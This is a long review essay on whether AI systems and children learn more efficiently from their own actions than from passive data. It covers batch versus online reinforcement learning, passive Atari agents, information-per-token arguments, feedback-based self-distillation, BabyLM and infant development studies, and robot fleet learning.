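*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) compares a batch learner, which must settle on a policy using only a fixed dataset, with an online learner, which can use the result of each query to choose the next. The paper gives the batch learner favorable conditions. Its queries are the best set that someone could choose in advance if they knew every world the learner might be in, but not which one it is actually in. Each query reveals the exact reward and the exact probability of each next state, as if the learner had repeated it infinitely often.

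In his hard case, the learner can take a safe option worth ½ or choose an action *a*, an arrow with d components and a length of at most 1. Each world has a hidden arrow *w*. Actions that point almost exactly along *w* earn a reward in some worlds and nothing in others, and all other actions earn nothing in any world. Every action gives a clue about *w*, because the better *a* lines up with *w*, the more likely the game is to continue.

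An online learner can try one action along each of the d axes, work out *w* from the odds that the game continues, and then try an action along *w* to see whether the reward is there. That takes d + 1 queries. The batch learner can work out *w* from the same clues, but unless the helper happened to include an action close to *w*, the learner can only guess whether the reward is there. To be safe in every world, the helper has to cover every direction, and the number of directions grows exponentially with d. Zanette gives the growth as roughly (1/(1 − γ))^d, where γ is the discount factor. His exact bound is smaller, but for γ = 0.99 and d = 20 it is still more than 70 billion queries, compared with 21 for the online learner.

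A batch learner is like an engineer who can tell from her logs which server failed but has none from that server. More logs from the other servers wouldn't help her. She would normally go and inspect the failed server, but a batch learner can't collect new data.

The size of the gap depends on the set-up. In Zanette's proof, the task goes on indefinitely, the value of the best policy is a linear function of d known features, and the worlds are designed to be as hard as possible. If the task has a fixed number of steps T, about dT well-chosen queries with exact answers are enough for a batch learner. If there are only a few situations and actions, the helper can query them all. So the proof shows that the gap can be enormous, but not how large it is in ordinary tasks.

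The online learner also needs to adapt only once, after its first d queries. A developer who collected a dataset, studied it and went back for one more measurement would do just as well. The result favours learners that can collect the data they are missing, but it doesn't support updating weights after every step.

### Two networks, one stream of experience

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney, measures the difference between active and passive learning with real networks. Its two agents train on identical data, but only the active agent chooses the actions that produce the data. The setup is modelled on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein on pairs of kittens. Each agent has a network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action, and it picks the action with the highest estimate.

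Across 57 Atari games, with 200 million steps of play in each, the passive agent generally failed to learn properly from data that were good enough for its twin. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than three-quarters of situations on average.

The cause seems to be actions that the active agent rarely took. The two networks gave similar estimates for actions that were common in the recordings. For other actions, the passive network was extrapolating, and a single estimate that is much too high is enough to make an agent choose a bad action. An active agent lowers such an estimate after it tries the action and gets a poor result, but the passive agent learns only from the recordings, so it gets no results from its own choices to correct the estimate.

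Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation. Giving the passive network the same numerical targets as the active one narrowed the gap only slightly. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. It did better when the active agent acted at random more often, which put more of the alternatives into the recordings. Letting it learn from the active network's estimates for every action, including those the active agent didn't take, closed most of the gap, and in some games all of it.

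In a second version of the experiment, the researchers froze a trained agent and made a copy with identical weights. The original kept playing, and the copy trained on a record of that play. Although the copy started out just as good as the original and trained on the same kind of play it would have produced itself, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

Much of the gap disappeared when the passive agent generated 10 to 20% of its own training data, and all of it disappeared when the agent generated half. So a learner may be able to get most of its experience from others, as long as it regularly tests its own choices of action.

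These experiments concern methods that estimate the value of actions nobody took. A network that only copies recorded moves doesn't need such estimates, so the results are weak evidence about pretraining on text. In earlier work, passive agents learned well from a record of all 200 million steps, while the passive agent here normally drew on only the latest million. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that this smaller store explains why their agent did worse, although a somewhat larger one mostly delayed its falling behind instead of preventing it. If they are right, a passive learner can partly make up for not choosing its own actions, but it needs much more data.

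### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Text has an advantage over a recording of someone playing Atari because much of it describes people trying things and explaining what happened. Dupoux and colleagues list trouble with cause and effect among the weaknesses of learning by observation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that this weakness does not affect all learning by observation.

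Lampinen and colleagues built a small world with five variables, A to E, and changed which variables influenced which in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A network learned only by imitating records of the expert, and in all of those records D had no influence on E, direct or indirect. The network then had to maximise E in worlds where D was the main influence on it. It ran the experiments, found the new link, and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, including rules based on correlation.

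In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment on just those five, even for combinations it had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of finding out whether an object's colour, shape or texture earned a reward. In these examples, the correct answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could still handle cases where the answer was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

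So a network can learn how to experiment by watching. But watching can't give it the result of a new experiment, and in follow-up tests the network had to intervene for itself. Lampinen and colleagues write that they do not mean to suggest passive learning is as beneficial as active learning. The records also had to contain an expert's experiments, and there were so many records that the network never saw the same episode twice. Although the study is good evidence about what passive data can teach, it is therefore poor evidence about how much data that takes.

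The network's weights were fixed when it ran its own experiments, which may be the most useful detail for the wider debate. It benefited from acting because it kept the results in its context. The treasure hunt also requires only that the learner keep the clues in its context and know how to use them.

### One bit per attempt

None of these comparisons accounts for how much computation an attempt takes. A pass or fail gives a model at most 1 bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if its chance of passing is 1%, according to H(p), the formula behind Patel's worry about starting from scratch. This is true whether the attempt took ten tokens or a million. Seeing a correct answer that the model would have produced one time in a hundred gives it log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, which is some eighty times as much.

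Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information a model can gain per token from next-token prediction and from reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). A model's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so learning which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits. Once a model can predict text well, he puts the figure at about 3 bits. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems, one attempt takes more than 10,000 tokens and provides at most one bit, or less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, or less than a millionth of a bit per token.

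Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn less. He adds that scoring partial success would raise the limit for reinforcement learning, and that much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a message board. He suspects that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what models learn more than the depth, so they get much better at what they practise and hardly better at anything else.

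Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning improves a model as much as letting it use 100 times more computation on its answers. The research group Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

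Reinforcement learning can work faster than this calculation would suggest. It can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay responding to Ord and Patel, proposes that the few bits the model receives are unusually useful. A pass-or-fail grade is entirely about the task, whereas most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with any particular task.

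The essay's best evidence is that reinforcement learning works better in practice than training a model to predict every token in its own successful attempts. By Ord's count, the second method should easily win, because it gives the model feedback on thousands of tokens at a time. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, does agree with Patel that a few bits of well-targeted feedback can improve a model that is already close to succeeding but can't teach a model language from scratch.

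It says little about how to assign credit to individual tokens. A pass mark measures the right thing, but it doesn't show which of ten thousand tokens led to the pass.

Recent experiments give another reason not to rely on counting bits, because in these experiments students sometimes learned more from feedback on fewer tokens. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, and the student adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). This is very close to DAgger, with a language model as the expert. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) found that a student with 0.6 billion weights reached an accuracy of 38.4% when trained on a random 80% of tokens, and 30.2% when trained on all of them. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (Zhao,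 Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a related method, with feedback only at the 10% of positions where the versions of the teacher from before and after its reinforcement learning disagreed most. Its students did better than with full feedback in seven of eight settings and equally well in the eighth.

### Getting more out of a failed attempt

The more practical reply to Ord and Patel is that a failed attempt usually provides more information than the fact that it failed. A program that crashes, for example, prints an error message with a line number. Ordinary reinforcement learning discards the message and uses only the score of zero. If every attempt in a group fails, the standard algorithm, GRPO, learns nothing, because it compares each attempt's score with the group's average and all the scores equal that average.

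Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message by making the model its own teacher. In one of their examples, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. Its answer includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The method then works like this:

1. The model reads its original answer again, this time with the feedback in its context. It doesn't write a new one.
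2. For each token, the software compares the probability the model gives it now with the probability it gave before.
3. Training moves the weights so that, without the feedback, the model's probabilities come closer to those it gave with the feedback.

If x is the question, f the feedback and y_t the token at position t, the credit for that token is

log π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

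where y_<t is the part of the answer before it. The credit is negative for tokens that look like mistakes in hindsight and near zero for the rest. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it can't single out the wrong one.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. It also helped when the environment returned only a pass or fail, because a successful attempt at a question can serve as feedback on the failed ones. Average accuracy in that setting was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. On very hard problems, which the model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 tries, the method found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Unlike a method that learns only from pass marks,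 it can make progress on such problems before its first success.

After five hours of training, however, GRPO was ahead on biology questions for both models that Hübotter and colleagues tried, and on tool use for one of them. The gains on programming were larger for larger models, which are better at using feedback in their context. Models get this ability mostly from pretraining, so part of the apparent efficiency of learning from action depends on the very large amount of passive data they have already been trained on.

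Song, Chen and colleagues, including Bagnell (a co-author of DAgger) and Zanette, work on the same problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026). They consider written criticism that is available during training but not afterwards, such as a person's comments on a draft. Rewarding a model only for improving its draft after criticism didn't work well, because its second drafts got better but its first drafts hardly changed. One of their two solutions trains the model to produce the corrected answer on its first attempt, and the other trains it to predict the criticism. Both beat standard reinforcement learning on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

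The first solution depends on what each second draft is compared with. Suppose criticism is so helpful that 99% of second drafts succeed, and the software compares each one with the average score in a group of eight. In 92% of groups all eight succeed, and the model learns nothing from them because every draft equals the average. Song and colleagues instead compare second drafts with the average score of the *first* drafts, so learning stops only when the first drafts are good too.

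In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues have the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, then train it to give the improved answer without that step. They report the largest gains in tasks where the model gets few instructions and must discover the rules by interacting. According to the theory, acting should help most in these tasks, because recorded data doesn't supply the rules.

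All these methods rely on the feedback being right. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models which train on written criticism may learn to follow it even when it is wrong. This is less of a concern with compiler errors, which are usually accurate about what failed, than with comments from users or other models. A confident paragraph of bad advice can do more damage than a single incorrect score.

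## Do children learn from less data because they act?

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. They also spend their days grabbing things, dropping them and asking for them back, but the evidence that they need less data because they act is weaker than it looks. Although acting seems to matter a lot for learning to move, children who can barely move still learn to talk, and models that only read or watch can learn a surprising amount from about as much data as a child gets.

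### How large the gap is

Estimates of how much language a child hears differ by a factor of about five. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) uses 2 to 7 million words a year, while *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) uses about 10 million. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) estimates that a child hears roughly 100 million words by age 13, with a plausible range of 50 to 200 million.

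The largest K2 model trained on about 17 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 13 trillion words, or 130,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. The ratio ranges from 65,000 to 260,000, depending on the estimate for the child. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes a rate of 30,000 words a day, at which hearing 13 trillion words would take about 1.2 million years.

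These ratios make models look more wasteful than they are, because models also learn things that 13-year-olds don't, such as tax law, organic chemistry and several programming languages. A fairer comparison is how much data children and models need to reach the same ability. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, makes this possible by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition, so a model in the larger track can see at most a billion words in total, usually ten passes over the same text.

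One of its main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 80.5% for Pythia-410m, a small language model trained on about 230 billion words. The best English score in the 2026 competition was 80.75% when *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) appeared. On this test, a model trained on a child-sized amount of text did as well as one trained on 2,300 times as much, or 230 times as much counting repeated passes over the same text.

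Models trained on a child-sized amount of text do much worse on knowledge of the world. One BabyLM test, EWoK, checks whether a model prefers sentences that fit everyday facts about objects, places and people. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reported that the top score in the 100-million-word track was 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%. So a large part of the gap may be in knowledge of the things sentences describe, and one would expect seeing and handling those things to help a child learn about them.

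Besides hearing words, children see, touch and get answers from the people around them, so *Reading Without a Reader* treats its own comparison as a rough illustration. Counting all that would shrink the ratio, though nobody has a good way to convert an hour of looking at a kitchen into pages of text. Pictures have not helped BabyLM models much so far. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry in the image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines, although the ready-made image data the organisers supplied may have held entrants back.

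Dupoux and colleagues propose building AI with two nested loops of learning, as in biology. The inner loop is one lifetime, and the outer loop, like evolution, adjusts the state in which each lifetime begins. If evolution counts as training, it is unfair to compare a newborn with a network of random weights. But evolution can't have passed on very much data. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most two bits each, or 6 billion bits in total, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. Ord estimates that GPT-4's weights can hold some 5,000 times as much. A newborn probably inherits something closer to a good way of learning, plus some hints, than to a pretrained model.

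### Children speed up

The gap is also not a fixed multiple. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He modelled the log-odds that a child says a given word as

ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H − δ

where t is the child's age, a₀ a reference age, H the number of waking hours in each unit of time, ξ the child's basic efficiency and δ the difficulty of the word. The interesting number is κ. If every hour of listening counts equally, κ is 1, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates run from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2¹¹, or 2,048. A typical child with a one-in-2,000 chance of saying some word at twelve months would have an even chance by her second birthday. With κ at 1, her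 chance would still be only one in 1,000.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard, and found that their κ stayed close to 1. The same proportional increase in words helped the models no more late in training than it had earlier.

Acting might contribute to this, since a two-year-old can walk over to things and ask what they are. Frank leaves room for changes in how children and their carers interact. He gives more attention to maturing memory and processing speed, and to "learning to learn", in which children use the words and grammar they already have to work out new ones. Language models do something similar with in-context learning, but only after far more text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, cite evidence that the circuits behind it form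 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is at least nineteen childhoods' worth. (Some of Frank's acceleration may also come from the mouth. Parents reported the words their children said, and toddlers get better at saying things.)

### The kitten carousel

The classic evidence that action matters comes from the kitten experiment that inspired the two Atari networks. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and pulled the other around, so both saw much the same things. After eight weeks, the researchers put them on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, while those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so.

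A follow-up experiment makes general timidity and weak legs less likely explanations. Held's team covered one eye at a time, so that each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, as Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) recount in *Rediscovering Richard Held*.

But other researchers had trouble replicating the original result. One team suspected that the riding kittens had simply been bored, so it gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads. Neither group could walk around, yet the kittens that paid more attention could tell the shallow side from the deep one. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, and may have learned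 from that. They also mention that the riding kittens in the 1963 experiment may have seen the drop perfectly well but never learned to connect what they saw with what their legs should do.

Held's experiments on people fit that reading rather well. He gave them prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked about learned to correct for the shift, but people whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. In a later version, people steered the wheelchair themselves and still failed to adapt, so being in control was not enough. They had to practise walking in order to fix their walking. (Several other teams found no difference between active and passive movement, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all.)

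Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to isolate the effect of control more strictly. They blindfolded 35 pairs of people and had each pair hold two sensors on a single sliding bar, which vibrated according to the distance of an object. One person moved the bar and the other's hand moved with it, then both judged which of two objects was wider. They found no evidence that controlling the bar improved perception, though several participants admitted to using tricks that had little to do with perceiving width.

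The animal and adult studies give decent support to the claim that learners have to act to learn how to act, and the passive Atari agent's difficulties fit that claim. The studies give much less support to the claim that learners have to act to learn what the world is like, and language learning is mostly of this second kind.

### Babies who crawl and children who never have

Babies who can move around by themselves are better at some spatial tasks. In one task, a baby watches someone hide a toy in place A several times and then in place B. Young babies keep searching at A. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews a study in which babies aged eight and a half months made this mistake less if they could crawl or had used a baby-walker than if they had never moved about alone. In another study, babies with less than four weeks' experience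 of moving by themselves did no better than babies with none, so practice seems to matter as well as reaching the milestone.

How much children explore may matter more than when they start to move. In work from Oudgenoeg-Paz's laboratory, the age at which children began to move around did not predict their spatial memory at ages four and six. How much they had explored as toddlers, by moving around or playing with blocks and nesting cups, did predict it. Early walkers explored more, which may be why other studies link early walking to later skills. But nobody assigned these children to explore or sit still, so the link with memory may arise because children who already have good spatial skills like blocks more.

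Illness provides a harsher test. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, can usually sit but cannot crawl or walk. Rivière's laboratory tested children of about two to three who had never moved around by themselves, even in a motorised wheelchair, against healthy children of the same age:

- Twelve of them searched for an object under one of several cups after the experimenter had turned the tray halfway round. They did as well as the healthy children.
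- Fourteen tracked an object through hidden moves among three locations, and did better than the healthy children.
- Twelve French-speaking children took a test of spatial words. They understood as many as the healthy children and used them more successfully, especially "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find hard.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving oneself around is neither necessary nor sufficient for these skills. They suggest that the children may watch more closely or get other people to do things for them. For example, a two-year-old who can't fetch a ball has good reason to learn to say exactly where it is, so that someone else can fetch it.

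That second suggestion complicates the result. These children used their legs less, but they could look where they liked, use their hands to some extent and give orders, which is also a way of acting on the world. The result therefore doesn't show that a child can do without action, only without crawling.

Type 1 spinal muscular atrophy is more severe, and without treatment most of these children never sit unaided. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a review of studies based on parents' vocabulary reports, describes an Italian group in which 81% had normal comprehension at eight months. However, *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with cognitive problems. There is little evidence either way. Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive performance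 of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, found only nine studies that met their criteria. Non-speaking children with cerebral palsy mostly build vocabulary more slowly than other children, but cerebral palsy comes from brain damage, so the delay may have little to do with their lack of movement.

### What a model learns from a child's camera

If acting were essential, a network that only watched a child's life should learn very little. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained such a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covers about 1% of the child's waking hours and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

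Their model turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance occurred together, and less alike if they did not. Over many examples, the list for "ball" becomes similar to the lists for the frames that tend to accompany it. In the test, the model chose which of four pictures matched a word. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 familiar concepts, where guessing would give 25%. When Vong and colleagues shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%.

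The model did much worse on pictures unlike the child's own surroundings. It scored 34.7% on single objects against white backgrounds, while CLIP got almost all of them right. So the model had begun to learn what words mean, but those meanings were often tied to how things looked in one household.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got further with vision alone. They used 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. They gave their network one full frame and a tenth of the next, from less than half a second later, and trained it to fill in the rest. To do that well, the network has to use the first frame for how things look and the few visible patches of the second for how they moved.

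Once the model was trained, Aw and colleagues could get answers from it by changing its input. To find the outline of a cup, they shifted one small patch of it and counted whatever moved with that patch in the predicted picture as part of the same object. This imitates a poke, although the network has never poked anything. With this method, the model judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, came close to specialised systems trained on human labels, and scored nearly 100% on most categories of a short test of what happens when a hand pushes or lifts things. The test didn't cover whether hidden objects still exist, which requires a longer memory. A version trained on only 132 hours of footage from a single child, about two weeks of waking life, did about as well on most tasks.

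V-JEPA2, a different video model, did poorly on the pushing and lifting test when trained on the same children's recordings, but did well when trained on its usual, much larger dataset. Both models learned passively from the same recordings, so the difference in their results must come from how they learned or how the researchers got answers from them.

In all of this head-camera work, the child chose what the model saw. She turned towards the cup, picked it up and held it close to her face, and her mother said "cup" because she was holding it. A model trained on the video benefits from those choices. Aw and colleagues partly answer this concern, because the same network did at least as well overall with more varied videos from the internet, which no toddler had steered. However, the people who filmed those videos also chose where to point the camera.

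### Giving a language model someone to talk to

In 2025, BabyLM added a track in which a small student model could learn by interaction. A larger teacher model, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, could correct or grade what the student wrote. The student could read at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million of its own. It had no access to the teacher's probabilities, which ruled out distillation.

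In the winning entry, BLM, the student continued a story, the teacher graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student was trained on those grades with reinforcement learning. BLM averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, while a text-only model based on the previous year's winner scored 63.0. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is "not currently as effective as simply pretraining on natural language corpora". For 2026, Choshen and colleagues merged the track into the main competition, partly because few people had entered and partly because no interactive entry had beaten the best text-only models.

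That comparison mixes up interaction with the design of the network. The organisers' own baselines allow a cleaner one, because two of them used the same design, GPT-2 Small:

| | Language tasks | Resemblance to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| Text with a teacher's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 |

The second column covers measures such as whether human readers slow down at words the model gave a low probability. Interaction made the model slightly less able and slightly more human in its habits. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), another team's model learned from dialogue and did far worse. Its best grammar score was 56.4%, compared with 72.2% for the baseline, though it got better at keeping track of which objects were in which box.

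This is weak evidence about children. The student in the organisers' baseline continued random passages from a fixed collection, so it never chose a topic or asked a question. Its writing affected only the next correction, whereas a toddler who says "juice" may be given some.

Researchers also keep finding ways to train models on less data without interaction. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track of 2025 trained its model to guess hidden words, adjusting which words to hide according to what the model still found difficult. This gives a passive learner some of the benefit of active learning, because it concentrates training where the model is weak, but it doesn't select new text. In 2026, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* described a redesigned network with a new training recipe that beat the organisers' GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine benchmarks.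 Entrants most often try putting simple text before difficult text, but this rarely wins.

### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

The cleanest test would be a kitten carousel for models. Give one model a child's opportunities to look, reach, move and babble, and give a passive twin the same stream of sights and sounds. The main explanations for children's efficiency predict different results:

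| Explanation | The model that acts | Its passive twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting itself | Needs far less data than today's models | Falls well behind |
| Inborn knowledge, for example of objects | Stays inefficient unless developers build the knowledge in | Does about as well as the active model |
| A better learning rule | Gains little until it has the better rule | Gains nearly as much from the same rule |
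| Social teaching | Gains if a responsive adult is there, but little when alone with toys | Gains less, because the lessons answer someone else's mistakes |
| Inborn rewards | Gains only if its rewards lead it to useful experiences | Does well if the active model had good rewards |

For early vision, the evidence favours a better learning rule. Aw and colleagues distinguish inheriting machinery for learning from inheriting content, and their network starts with no concept of an object. Vong and colleagues likewise used a fairly general method to learn first word meanings, without building in assumptions such as that different words have different meanings. Neither result proves that babies start without such knowledge, but both make it harder to argue that it is needed to learn these things.

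The social teaching explanation is consistent with the evidence from children with muscular atrophy, who made up for weak legs by directing other people. BabyLM came closer to testing this explanation than the others, but a language model that grades stories is a poor substitute for a parent who can see what the child is looking at.

Inborn rewards are harder to test, because a child's rewards influence the recordings before any model sees them. A baby who likes faces will produce a video full of faces, so a network that learns faces from it will appear not to have needed that preference. Dupoux and colleagues describe less obvious kinds of inherited help. Babies are short-sighted at birth and their muscles tend to work in groups, so they start with blurrier vision and fewer possible movements to try. They also babble before they sound anything like the people around them, and even children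 with hearing loss babble. If much of a child's efficiency comes from a body that is easy to learn with and an urge to use it, a model that gets only the freedom to act could try things for a very long time without learning much.

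## What have robots and game-playing agents gained from practice?

Practice has made robots faster and much more reliable at jobs that people had already shown them how to do. A few hundred or a few thousand attempts are often enough, but nearly all of these robots had first learned from a large set of recorded human demonstrations. Agents in video games have made similar gains, and one learned a long, difficult task without ever practising in the real game.

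### Folding shirts, with feedback

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has a model called π∗0.6 that controls a two-armed robot. It is a vision-language-action model, so it takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out motor commands. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which covered many jobs and many kinds of robot. They then improved it at one job at a time with a method called RECAP:

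1. Train the model on human demonstrations of the job.
2. Let the robot attempt the job, and have a person mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over the controls to correct a mistake.
3. Train a second network on all the attempts so far to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish.
4. Use those predictions to grade each action.
5. Retrain the robot model on all the data, good and bad, with a label on each action that reads "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot goes back to work, the software always supplies the positive label.
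6. Return to step 2.

Suppose the second network predicts that a half-folded shirt needs 400 more steps, and 50 steps later predicts 300. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer, so the action at the start of those 50 steps gets a grade of +50. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 450, the grade would have been −100. Actions whose grade exceeds a threshold for the job get the positive label, and so do all the expert's corrections. The labels let the model learn from failed attempts without copying them. Two standard methods did much worse on the same data.

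The jobs were folding laundry, making a double espresso on a commercial machine, and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. Throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, more than doubled for espresso and for the harder of two laundry jobs, and the failure rate fell by about half. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The final model succeeded in at least 90% of attempts at every job except the harder laundry job, where the team tested it on button-up shirts.

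These gains took little practice. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput by 50% without any human corrections. Boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with an expert ready to step in. Throughput dropped after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In another test, the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After 1,200 attempts, again without human corrections, it folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

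Amin and colleagues allow 200 seconds for a T-shirt, so 600 attempts take at most 33 hours of robot time, compared with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations beforehand. Practice was a small last stage, and we can't tell from this comparison whether 33 more hours of demonstrations would have helped as much. They probably wouldn't have made the robot much faster, since a robot that copies a person operating it remotely also copies that person's pace.

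π∗0.6 learns in batches. The robots collect attempts, the company retrains the model, and the robots start again. Each round of retraining even starts from the original pretrained weights, because Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift. What builds up from round to round is the collection of attempts, and the weights learn from it afresh each time.

### Updating the robots as they work

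In March 2026 Physical Intelligence came closer to robots that learn on the spot. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* describes a robot whose large model stays frozen while a much smaller network learns to adjust the movements the large model proposes. The small network can update hundreds of times a second on the robot itself, fast enough to improve the robot's behaviour after each attempt. The robot practises only the most delicate stage of a job, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

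In the median attempt, the original model took 228 time steps to plug in an Ethernet cable, and people steering the robot took 146. After practice, the robot took 66, and half of its attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data. It learned from 15 minutes of data collected in a two-hour session. That session was set aside for practice, and the company says the method could later allow learning during ordinary work.

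The robot maker AgiBot's system, *SOP* (2026), updates the whole model while a fleet of robots keeps working. Each robot uploads its attempts to a central computer, which trains continuously and sends back new weights within seconds or tens of seconds. The robot switches to them only between attempts. Adding robots cut the time needed to reach a given level of skill almost in proportion. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built on this system in *Learning while Deploying*, using 16 robots that shared one policy for eight jobs, including restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice.

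The strongest result so far comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), which used up to 96 AgiBot robots and tested the trained policies on two others that had supplied no training data. After training on demonstrations, the robots' average success rate across five jobs was 36.3%, and training on human corrections raised it to 81.0%. The robots then learned from their own successful attempts, and the average rose to 97.3%. During this last stage, people only marked attempts as successes or failures and reset the scene.

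The hardest job to do quickly was packing a phone, which takes two to three minutes and involves putting the phone, a manual, a cable, a charger and a case into a box and closing it. The robots' failures fell from 25 to 2 in 120 trials, raising their success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. People steering the robots succeeded 75% of the time.

The method uses failures to choose which parts of successful attempts to emphasize in training. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end. It searches the successful attempts for moments when the scene and the robot's arms looked similar, then trains the policy more often on what the robots did next. If a robot fumbles the charger, for example, the policy gets extra training on attempts in which the charger went in.

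That search made a large difference. With 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7% on phone packing, but training equally on all successful attempts gave 64.2%, well below the 79.2% the robots started with. With only eight robots, even the full method left them worse than before, perhaps because they didn't collect enough kinds of success to learn from. This team's version of RECAP also ended slightly below the starting point after a single round, at 75.0%. So practice can make a robot worse, and collecting experience is only part of the problem.

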